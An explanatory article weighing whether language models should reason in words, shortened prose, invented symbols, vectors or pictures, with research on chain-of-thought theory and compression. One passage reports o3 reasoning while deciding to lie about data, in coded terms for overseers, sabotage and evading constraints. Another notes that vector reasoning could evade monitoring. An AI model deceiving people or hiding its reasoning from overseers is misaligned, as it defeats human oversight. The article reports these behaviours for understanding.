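# Should AI Systems Reason in Words, Compact Concepts or Images?

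## Words, compact codes and pictures as ways for a machine to think

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When given a hard problem, a model usually writes out its working in ordinary sentences before it answers, which makes its answers much more accurate. But between one word and the next, the model computes with long lists of numbers, and a growing number of researchers ask why its working has to be put into words at all. The alternatives they propose include clipped prose, invented symbols, numerical codes, and pictures that a model draws for its own use.

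### One pass, and how a result gets to the next

Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes how a language model ordinarily produces text. The model splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which uses arithmetic to adjust every vector based on the others. The vector for "bank" therefore comes out differently depending on whether "river" or "loan" came before it. The model uses the last vector from the final layer, which researchers call the hidden state, to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and it picks one. This completes one pass, and the model then adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure.

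Picking a single token discards much of the information in the model's hidden state, which is a long list of finely graded numbers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most about 16 bits of information. If two continuations were almost equally likely, the token shows only which one was picked.

A pass also has a fixed depth, because the number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. Some problems consist of steps that each need the result of the step before. For example, starting from 3 and repeatedly squaring and keeping the last two digits gives 3, 9, 81, 61, 21. The obvious way to reach the fifth number is to work out the fourth first. A model that writes "61" as part of its working, called the chain of thought, can use it on the next pass because it is now part of the input. Later passes can also use some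 of the vectors from earlier ones, but only in higher layers than those that produced them. The eleventh layer of a later pass can use what the tenth layer computed for an earlier token, but the first layer cannot. In a standard model, only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

Theoretical work shows that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, solve more kinds of problem. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer with a fixed number of layers, low-precision numbers and no written steps can solve only problems within a class called AC<sup>0</sup>, roughly those that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve at a fixed depth however long the input grows. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates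 can solve. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly raised accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially in models with few layers. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length helps modestly, while one that grows in proportion to the input is enough for every "regular language", the class of patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that, with no limit on the chain's length, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, by keeping the machine's history in the tokens it generates.

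These proofs show that suitable settings of the network exist, but training may fail to find them. The proofs also don't depend on what the tokens mean. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", and a state can be an English word, an arbitrary mark or, with some changes to the network, a vector.

### The alternatives, by distance from ordinary language

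| Medium | One step of the reasoning | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened prose | A sentence cut down to its content words | Terse but familiar words |
| Invented symbols | A new token that stands for a longer stretch of text | A mark that needs a key |
| Concept vectors | One vector for a whole sentence or idea | Numbers, which a decoder may turn back into a sentence |
| Continuous thoughts | The model's own hidden state, which goes back in as the next input in place of a word | Numbers, with no sentence behind them |
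| Generated pictures | An image that the model draws and then takes in again | A picture |
| Image-like vectors | A vector of the sort a model uses for images, which it never draws | Numbers |

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use vectors, describes some that fall between words and continuous thoughts. One family feeds the model a weighted average of the vectors for several ordinary tokens, so that a step can be mostly "left" and partly "right". Another has a second network learn a codebook, a fixed table of entries, and replaces stretches of text with the entries that fit them best. These entries are invented symbols, each with its own vector. Other designs add no steps and instead run some of the layers several times before the model produces a token. Researchers call reasoning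 latent whenever its intermediate steps stay in vectors. The table isn't ordered by legibility, since a drawing is further from language than a continuous thought but much easier to look at.

A delivery robot might be told to "take the parcel through the side door unless the dog is loose". As text, this instruction is twelve words long, and anyone who knows English can check it.

As a vector, the robot's instruction might begin 0.21, −1.07, 0.88 (the figures are made up) and run on for a thousand entries or more, no single one of which stands for the dog. The vector may still have structure. A preprint from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft Research, reported in Russian by The Insider in *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*, tested whether models store each word together with its role in the sentence. The researchers replaced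 the real vectors with substitutes built by that rule. One model, GPT-OSS, then did almost as well as before on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar; the largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic. When the researchers edited the vectors to move "clever" from the poet to the spy in "the spy helped the clever poet", the model behaved as if it had read about a clever spy. Such edits worked 90% of the time on average. So a vector for the robot's instruction could plausibly keep "loose" attached to the dog and not to the parcel. It is harder to say whether it would keep the force of "unless", because swapping adjectives does not test that.

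A sketch could show the house from above, with a parcel at the gate, an arrow to the side door and a dog on a chain. It includes the door's position, which the sentence leaves out. The artist needs some device to express "unless", perhaps a second panel with the dog off its chain and the arrow crossed out.

### Cost, expressive power and legibility

In their survey *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) favour vectors, describing them as efficient, flexible and true to fine detail, but they acknowledge that people cannot read them directly. These properties are best judged separately, because a medium can do well on one and badly on another.

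Cost is the simplest to measure and the simplest to get wrong. Fewer tokens do not always mean less computation, since a model may run its layers many times over for each token it writes, and a picture that counts as one step can take more work than a paragraph. (How much of ordinary written reasoning is padding is a question for measurement.)

In principle, reasoning in words doesn't limit what a model can compute, because with unlimited written steps it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Advocates of vectors or pictures therefore have to argue that words are limited in practice, either because some contents, such as a shape or uncertainty between almost equally likely answers, take impractically many words to express, or because a model loses them when it picks a token.

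Legibility is a matter of degree. A person may be able to see a step and understand it without knowing whether it played any part in producing the answer. This problem also applies to chains of thought in plain English, and there is dispute about how far developers can rely on them to monitor a model.

### From Leibniz to neuralese

People wanted a compact code for ideas long before computers existed. In the seventeenth century, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a "universal character", a script with a sign for every simple idea, in which people would settle arguments by calculation. In one trial version, he used numbers as the signs. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", the rational animal, is their product, 6. Because 2 divides 6, every man is an animal. Leibniz never completed the catalogue of simple ideas that the scheme needed.

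Removing ambiguity from a language makes it harder for people to use. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) mention an artificial language designed to remove all ambiguity, which proved too complicated for people to learn and has since been revised repeatedly. They argue that ambiguity is useful because it lets speakers leave out what listeners already know and reuse short words for different things. A code without ambiguity needs a far larger vocabulary and longer expressions. A machine may be able to handle a vocabulary too large for any person to learn, which is part of the appeal of reviving the idea for machines, but also part of why people would have trouble reading the result.

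The word "neuralese" dates from work on machines that communicate with each other. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by exchanging vectors. In one game, two simulated cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. Training rewards them for success but doesn't specify what their messages should mean, so nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether the cars were reporting their exact coordinates or only signalling when they entered the crossing.

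To translate the messages, Andreas and his co-authors needed a definition of "same meaning" that did not depend on a bilingual speaker. They proposed that a vector and an English phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They measured the mismatch between the two sets of beliefs as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the contexts in which the message occurs. A perfect translation has a mismatch of zero. For a simplified game with a rational listener, they proved that if the mismatch is at most D, translation lowers the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most √(2D). For example, a mismatch of 0.02 lowers the reward by at most 0.2.

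"Translating Neuralese" considers a rival definition, on which a good translation is one that makes the listener act correctly, but rejects it because of cases like this. One language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other can say only "few sides" or "many sides". The listener has to pull a lever according to whether the shape is large or small. "Many" is the most truthful translation of "hexagon", but only "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever. A translation can therefore lead to the right action and still leave the listener with a false belief, so anyone who wants to decode a machine's private reasoning has to choose whether to aim for right actions or true beliefs.

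The word "neuralese", once used for messages between agents, now refers to vectors that a single model passes to itself. It reached a wider public in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

### People who reason without language

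Quanta Magazine opens its article on wordless reasoning in machines with some neuroscientists' claim that much human thought does not use language. The evidence for that claim is good. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who can no longer form or understand sentences but can still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Some people show the opposite pattern, with fluent language but impaired reasoning. When healthy adults do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code, brain scans show almost no activity in the areas that respond to language.

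Formal logic seemed the kind of thinking most likely to depend on language, because it resembles grammar. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who scored at or near chance on grammar and had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers showed them lists of numbers before and after a hidden change (5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7) and asked them to find the rule. S.A. solved 19 of 25 and G.S. 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people their age. Both scored well above the average for their age on a test of visual patterns. They could also convey the rules with gestures or a sketch, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *separating logic and language*. In healthy volunteers, the brain's language areas responded less than a quarter as strongly to working out a rule as to reading sentences,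 and no more strongly to harder syllogisms than to easy ones.

One objection is that, across groups of aphasic patients, worse language tends to go with worse reasoning. Another is that a verbal task can disrupt a non-verbal one done at the same time. Kean and colleagues answer that strokes damage neighbouring brain areas together, and that many of the interference studies lack a control task of equal difficulty or occupy the speech system rather than grammar. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects the framing on theoretical grounds and holds that language creates thoughts, chiefly for communication with oneself. Two patients is a small sample, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that logic requires working language. Their cases don't show whether a person needs language to learn to reason, since both had used it for decades before their injuries. Deaf children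 who grow up with little access to language do learn mathematics and relational reasoning, though some of their abilities develop late.

None of this carries over directly to machines, because a brain can hold an intermediate result in its own activity for as long as a problem lasts, and a standard language model cannot. Without its chain of thought, the model has to reach the answer within the depth of a single pass. It uses written words to hold intermediate results, which S.A. never needed words to do. The closer human parallel is jotting things down. Kean and colleagues allow that words, digits and diagrams help people by letting them offload partial results, but they do not know whether words are better for this than other symbols.

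Models also learn from text, which is full of human reasoning. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, warned in Quanta Magazine that moving to continuous vectors could open up "all kinds of possibilities that aren't actually going to be helpful". The patients' scores bear on whether reasoning without language is possible, but not on how much computation it takes or how easily people can follow it. Kean and colleagues leave open whether language and logic are separate because the two tasks make different demands or because of an accident of evolution, and they suggest using neural networks to find out.

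## What reasoning in words costs, and how far the words can be cut

The case against reasoning in words usually starts with a complaint about waste. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes two such complaints. For every token that brings the answer closer, a model has to write several "glue tokens" such as "the" and "is", and after every pass it squeezes a rich vector into a single token. For this to justify a new medium, four things have to be true:

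1. Much of the text in a chain of thought does no reasoning work.
2. Choosing one word discards information that the model had.
3. That information would have helped with later steps.
4. The gain survives the cost of training a model to work in the new medium.

These claims are separate. A model that pads its reasoning could write less and still use English, and a model could discard a lot of information that it would never have used. Ordinary text models are enough to test for padding and lost information. Testing whether the lost information would help, and whether training can achieve that gain, requires models that take their own vectors as input.

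### How much a token can carry, and how much it does

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as much. Published calculations differ mainly in the size of the model. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of about 2,700. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes the forecasting scenario AI 2027, which estimates that a token holds roughly as much information as one of the thousands of numbers in the vector.

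This kind of capacity counts every pattern of digits the vector could hold, but a pattern is usable only if the model can produce it on purpose and its later layers can tell it from others. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) therefore gives the capacity of m vectors as m × d<sub>eff</sub> × log₂ B bits, where d<sub>eff</sub> is the number of effective entries in each vector and B is the number of distinguishable values each can take. To use invented values for d<sub>eff</sub> and B, if only 200 of the 8,192 entries were effective, with four distinguishable values each, the vector would carry only 400 bits, or about 23 tokens' worth. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) sets a similar limit, which depends on how many bits per entry stay reliable despite noise.

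*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measured how much text a vector can hold when it is optimised only for that purpose. The researchers adjusted special input vectors until a language model could reproduce a given text from them. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector. Even if every token had carried the full 17 bits that Llama's vocabulary allows, 448 tokens would come to about 7,600 bits, less than a quarter of the raw capacity of a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each. The researchers also had to search for these vectors, whereas a model working on a problem has to produce its vector in one pass.

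Tokens also carry less information than they could. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, measured the uncertainty in each next-token prediction across 10,000 chains of thought from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Outside common stock phrases, the average was 1.27 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice between two or three equally likely words. So the model typically has few likely candidates for the next word, and picking one loses little information about the alternatives.

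The model may lose more information about other things. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, counts real ambiguity about which next step is right among the losses. But "discards" is too strong a word, because the higher layers of later passes can still consult the earlier vectors and so might recover the ambiguity. The model does lose the chance to start again from the bottom of the network with that ambiguity intact, and bit counts don't measure how much that matters.

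### Cutting the prose

The simplest test for padding is to ask a model to write less. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to use at most five words per reasoning step and showed them human-written examples. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops and has 12 left after giving some away, and the model must work out how many he gave away. The ordinary chain of thought takes several numbered sentences, while the draft reads "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

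*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) replaced the word limit with three kinds of shorthand: arrows between concepts ("#Seoul → #South Korea → Won"), equations, and specialists' abbreviations. A small separate model picks the style for each question. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead retrained models on correct chains from which the tokens scored as least important had been deleted. The remaining text reads like "Marcus half Leo's age twice Marcus". Llama-3.1-8B could expand such fragments back into full sentences.

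All three methods worked mainly on chains of a few hundred tokens. Newer reasoning models write thousands, and two methods from 2026 shorten these with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, track the shortest correct solution found so far for each problem. A concise correct answer gets the full reward, a longer correct one gets less, and a wrong one gets nothing. They report responses up to 77% shorter on mathematics benchmarks, with higher accuracy. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, compare the model's confidence in each token with its average over the whole response. Once a response exceeds its length limit, they penalise everything except the stretches with the highest confidence.

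| Method | Model | Test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word steps (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | GSM8K | 205 → 44 | 95.4% → 91.1% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sports questions | 189 → 14 | 93.2% → 97.3% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 195 → 98 | 70.7% → 52.5% |
| Three shorthands (Aytes and colleagues) | Average of seven | 15 datasets | 228 → 60 | 79.1% → 78.0% |
| Deleted tokens (Xia and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 313 → 181 | Loss under 0.4 points |
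| | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 213 → 113 | 86.2% → 78.2% |
| Penalty for excess length (Zeng and colleagues) | Qwen-8B | Four mathematics sets | 6,252 → 1,476 | 61.9% → 62.7% |
| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Four mathematics sets | 4,741 → 1,698 | 59.6% → 56.1% |

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o lost four points on it, which nearly doubled its error rate, from 4.6% to 8.9%. The largest saving in the table, Claude's on sports questions, reflects Claude's long starting point as much as the method. Before its reasoning was shortened, Claude used 189 tokens on these questions, compared with GPT-4o's 29.

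Smaller models tend to lose more accuracy when their reasoning is shortened. With the three shorthands, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.6% to 64.7% on mathematics, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B rose from 84.2% to 86.9%. Long reasoning is also harder to trim. Zhao and colleagues cite independent re-tests in which TokenSkip lost more than 20 points on long chains of reasoning at similar compression.

Part of Qwen-8B's strong result may come from shorter responses finishing before the token limit. Zeng and colleagues cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, and before the extra training the model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. Many of its attempts were probably cut off before they finished. A cutoff also seems to weaken their claim to beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at matched lengths, since two of the comparison models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved nothing.

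Researchers also disagree about which words are unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues think highly predictable phrases ("let us verify") carry little content and less predictable tokens carry the substance. Zeng and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, treating tokens in which the model has low confidence as wasteful. Whether a word is padding also depends on where it comes. In one chain that Zeng and colleagues examined, an early "Wait" led the model to notice that it had misread the question, and scored above average. Another "Wait", more than a thousand tokens later, scored far below average because it led the model to recheck a step it had already confirmed, wasting about 700 tokens.

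Tighter phrasing alone saves much less than these methods do. When Zhao and colleagues merged stock phrases into single new tokens and deleted nothing, chains shrank by 8.1% on average. They also found more phrases of checking and recovery in correct chains, and more repeated hedging in incorrect ones. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to delete every predictable phrase. In theory, an ideal code could save far more, because one token can carry 17 bits, enough for about thirteen tokens that average 1.27 bits each. But the model would then have to make thirteen tokens' worth of choices in a single pass, and it may need the computation from separate passes as much as it needs the words.

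### Dots in place of words

Experiments with filler tokens, meaningless symbols that take the place of a chain of thought, separate the two. In early tests, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with a row of dots before the answer than without them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then built tasks on which dots should help. In one, the model sees a list of digit pairs and has to decide whether it contains three pairs whose first digits add up to a number ending in zero and whose second digits do too. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. With dots, a tiny model with 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers) reached 100% on this task and 94% on a second one. Without dots, it failed the first task even with five times as many training steps.

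The dots helped because each one gave the model another position at which to compute. Each position could add up a different pair, and the answer position could then collect the results. But a dot cannot carry a result back to the first layer as a written number can, so adding dots allows more parallel work without allowing a longer sequence of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with a reasonable number of dots stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

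The model was also hard to teach. It learned to use the dots only after training on written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. It did not learn from solutions in which each step depended on the one before, as steps usually do when people work through a problem.

Large models have since picked up the ability without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Gains were smaller on other tasks. DeepSeek rose only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. When the researchers copied the vectors at the filler positions from one problem into another, the model's output on the second problem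 shifted towards the first problem's answer, so the model was using what it computed at those positions.

These results complicate the claim about padding. A "the" in the middle of a chain of thought may contribute nothing by its meaning but still allow the model extra computation, which is lost when the word is deleted. This could partly explain why heavy cuts do more harm on harder problems, though the experiments on shortened prose do not separate the effect of losing meaning from the effect of losing computation.

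### "Watchers", "illusions" and "marinade"

The methods above shorten reasoning deliberately, but reinforcement learning can also change its vocabulary unintentionally. In September 2025, researchers released reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model had written while deciding to lie about scientific data. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes phrases from it such as "Glean disclaim disclaim" and notes that people online have begun to call this language Thinkish. A glossary reproduced in *On Thinkish*, a post on the language blog Languagehat, takes "watchers" to mean human overseers, "fudge" to mean sabotage and "cunning" to mean getting around constraints.

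Other words are harder to interpret. *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade" recur with no visible connection to any task. The post considers whether such repetition is an accident of training. If a model reasons well, repeats a few words pointlessly and still gets the right answer, the reward makes the whole sequence more likely, including the repetitions. The post compares this to a spandrel, a biologist's term for a feature that evolved as a by-product of something else.

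A rival explanation is that the odd words have acquired special meanings that are useful to the model. This is plausible for "watchers", which appears where a reference to overseers makes sense. It is less plausible for a word repeated ten times, because repetition makes the text longer and is therefore poor shorthand. The filler results leave open a third possibility, that repeated words give the model room to compute, regardless of their meaning. Deleting the words and checking whether accuracy falls would help decide between these explanations. Another suggestion is that safety training multiplied the repetitions by acting directly on the written reasoning.

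It is also unclear how widespread the habit is. In an exchange in *The unintelligibility is ours*, also on LessWrong, one side says newer models do this less or not at all. The other points to excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published by the evaluation group METR, that also contain "marinade" and "illusions". The three OpenAI models may share a base model, the network before reinforcement learning. If so, they could have inherited the vocabulary from a common source and would not be three independent cases of drift.

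### What a discrete choice is good for

*The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, another LessWrong post, defends squeezing the output of each pass into about 17 bits, though it concedes that this looks insane. If a model passes a long vector from step to step, it also passes along any small errors in the vector. Choosing a word removes errors too small to change the choice, much as retyping a smudged page removes the smudges. Larger errors show up as a wrong word, which a later step can detect and correct.

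Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put this into mathematics. For reasoning in words, they prove that noise too small to change any word leaves the final word unchanged. This follows almost directly from how they define the noise. For reasoning in vectors, they give the expected squared error after M steps as

(1 − L<sup>2M</sup>) / (1 − L²) × dσ²

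where d is the number of entries in the vector, σ² is the variance of the noise added to each entry at every step, and L is the most that one step can stretch the difference between two vectors. If L is 1.1, the error after ten steps is about 27 times that of a single step. If L is 0.9, it is 4.6 times as large, and it never exceeds 5.3 times however long the chain.

The formula proves less than the paper claims, because L is the largest possible stretch and so the formula generally gives only an upper limit on the error. It shows that errors could compound, but a model that learned to shrink differences at each step would keep them small. Words are also vulnerable to noise, since noise just large enough to tip a close choice produces an entirely wrong word.

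The experimental evidence favours some discrete steps. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of theorem proving, had a model repeatedly apply an operation, such as a reordering, to a hidden state and then read out the result. When the intermediate states stayed as vectors, the success rate beyond two steps was between 0.01 and 0.06. A version that tied each state to a discrete token had a success rate of 1.0 at every depth, although another version with discrete tokens worked only partly. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the most important fifth of the words in each training step and replaced the rest with vectors. Average accuracy was 9.6% higher, in relative terms, than with the fully latent methods they compared on GPT-2, and 5.1% higher on Llama-3.2-1B. Keeping important words also worked better than keeping random or unimportant ones.

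This kind of cleaning up helps exact arithmetic the most, but it may hurt on problems where a model needs to keep several options open. Zou and colleagues cite results for Coconut, a method that feeds a model's hidden states back in as input. Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a test where exploring several paths helps, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

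The other argument for words is that a model reasoning in English can imitate the many worked solutions, corrections and proofs on the internet. Terse drafts are much rarer there. When Xu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for five-word steps without giving examples, it scored 65.5% on GSM8K, barely above the 61.9% it scored with no reasoning and far below the 90.4% it scored with full sentences. They suspect that the model had seen too little writing of that kind, and expect that training on drafts would close much of the gap. Vectors are at a greater disadvantage, because there is no existing library of good ones for a model to copy.

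## Invented symbols and text stored as pictures

No human writing uses invented symbols either, but a model still picks each one from a fixed list, as it does with words. Researchers have built such lists in two ways. One team gave models a few dozen symbols with no preset meaning, and the models learned to use them during training. Another team turned written reasoning into pictures of text and compressed the pictures into codes.

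### Sixty-four blank symbols

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method from IBM called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which adds 64 new tokens, labelled only with letters, to an existing language model. In one example, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. A model that reasons in words uses eight steps to work out the distance from A to B. The retrained model writes a short string of symbols, beginning C, AE, F, A, and gives the same answer, 120 km.

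At first, the vector for each symbol is random, so the symbols are useless to the model. A warm-up makes them useful over three rounds, each with two phases. In the first phase, the researchers give the model a sequence containing a question, a written chain of thought, a string of symbols and the correct answer. The model can use the written reasoning when it processes the symbols, but the researchers block it from doing so when it predicts the answer. Information from the written reasoning can therefore reach the answer only through the vectors that the model computes at the symbols' positions. The symbols are random in the first round, and in later rounds the model chooses them with the written reasoning in view. In the second phase, the researchers remove the written reasoning, so the model must choose symbols from the question alone. It then trains on those symbols together with the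 correct answer.

The paper expresses this bottleneck as an inequality:

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

Here X is the question, C the written reasoning, Z the symbols, Y the answer and H the vectors at the symbols' positions. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The answer can contain no more information about the written reasoning than those vectors hold, and a longer string of symbols has more vectors. The right-hand side contains H because the symbols also give the model places to compute, as rows of dots do.

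In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model produces several strings and answers for the same question, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, grades each answer from 0 to 10. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. When the finished model gets a new question, it can at first choose only from the 64 symbols and an end marker. After the end marker, or after 128 symbols, it returns to its full vocabulary and writes the answer in ordinary text.

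The table compares this method with the same models after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on written reasoning.

| Model | Test | Score, words → symbols | Tokens, words → symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6 → 90.8 | 1,671 → 144 |
| | AlpacaEval (general requests) | 58.4 → 60.8 | 496 → 225 |
| | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58.1 → 58.8 | 735 → 171 |
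| | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 → 50.5 | 1,382 → 174 |
| | AIME 2025 | 25.6 → 24.4 | 9,343 → 3,438 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 95.0 → 94.6 | 1,832 → 167 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | MATH-500 | 73.8 → 74.4 | 1,587 → 153 |

The largest saving, 11.6-fold, is on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. These counts include both the reasoning and the answer, which matters most on AIME. The model can write at most 128 symbols, so about 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens on AIME must have been ordinary text. It was probably still doing most of its working in words, and it scored barely higher than the 23.3% it scored before any of this training. Some of the short answers also contain working. Asked about a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15, the model names Heron's formula and gives the half-perimeter and the area before the height. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' built-in "thinking mode",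 so the comparison is with moderately long chains of thought, not the longest these models can write.

The symbols seem to help. Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% on MATH-500 before training, and 78.6% when the researchers trained it with a row of identical pause tokens in place of the symbols. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised the score to 85.8%, the warm-up to 88.0%, and the warm-up plus reinforcement learning to 90.8%. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up left it at 82.0%. The results don't include a model fine-tuned on answers alone and then given reinforcement learning, which would show how much of the final gain comes from better answers rather than better symbols.

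### What the symbols are used for

During reinforcement learning, the model began using the symbol F far more than any other. The final frequencies roughly followed a power law, with a few very common symbols and many rare ones, much like word frequencies in a natural language. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses certain symbols for recurring concepts. This is weak evidence, because randomly typed text shows a similar pattern when the typist's random keys include a space bar that divides the text into "words". A symbol that served only as filler would also be very common.

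Shuffling the symbols is a better test. When the researchers put each string into random order before the model answered, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about where the model had started. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling had lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points, so the later training made the order matter more. Keeping only the first 32 symbols reduced accuracy to 84.6%. The model therefore relies on some structure in the strings, but these experiments don't show what any symbol stands for, and the paper leaves that to future work.

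It isn't surprising that such a short string could be enough. A choice among 64 symbols carries at most 6 bits, so a full string of 128 symbols carries at most 768 bits. Zhao and colleagues measured 1.27 bits per token in QwQ-32B's chains of thought, and at that rate 768 bits is as much as about 600 tokens of written reasoning.

### A page of text as a picture

The second way of making a code is optical compression, which means drawing text as an image so that a model can hold it in fewer units. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested how far this can go. (OCR, or optical character recognition, converts pictures of text into text.) Their system cuts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches, which a compressor reduces to 256 vectors called vision tokens. A small language model then tries to reproduce the original text from them. They ran the system on 100 English pages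 at two smaller image sizes, which gave 64 and 100 vision tokens per page.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | 64 vision tokens: compression, accuracy | 100 vision tokens: compression, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5×, 96.5% | 6.7×, 98.5% |
| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8×, 93.8% | 7.5×, 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2×, 83.8% | 8.5×, 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1×, 85.9% | 9.7×, 96.8% |
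| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5×, 79.3% | 10.6×, 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7×, 76.4% | 11.3×, 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7×, 59.1% | 12.6×, 87.1% |

Accuracy stays near 97% up to about tenfold compression and then falls. The figure for nearly twentyfold compression is based on four pages. Wei and colleagues point out that longer pages may also have more complicated layouts, so blurring may not be the only cause of the decline.

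A model can process a picture of a page as fewer vectors than the text on it, because a vision token, unlike a text token, isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. The saving doesn't extend to disk space. Goedecke notes in the blog post *Should LLMs just treat text content as an image?* that a screenshot of a text file takes up about 200 times as much space as the file. Researchers have fit 448 text tokens into one vector by searching for the best vector, while DeepSeek's encoder fits only ten per vector but needs no search.

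Optical compression is a way of storing writing and has little to do with thinking in pictures. A photograph of the delivery robot's written instruction shows letters but not where the door is, and it expresses "unless" just as the sentence does, with the word itself.

Wei and colleagues also suggest using the technique as memory. A chatbot could store earlier parts of a conversation as images and shrink them as they age, so that old text takes up less space and gradually blurs, as human memories fade. This is a crude way to summarise because it ignores how important the text is. A person summarising a conversation would keep a remark about a penicillin allergy and drop the small talk, but blurring by age degrades both, and degrades the remark about the allergy more if it came first.

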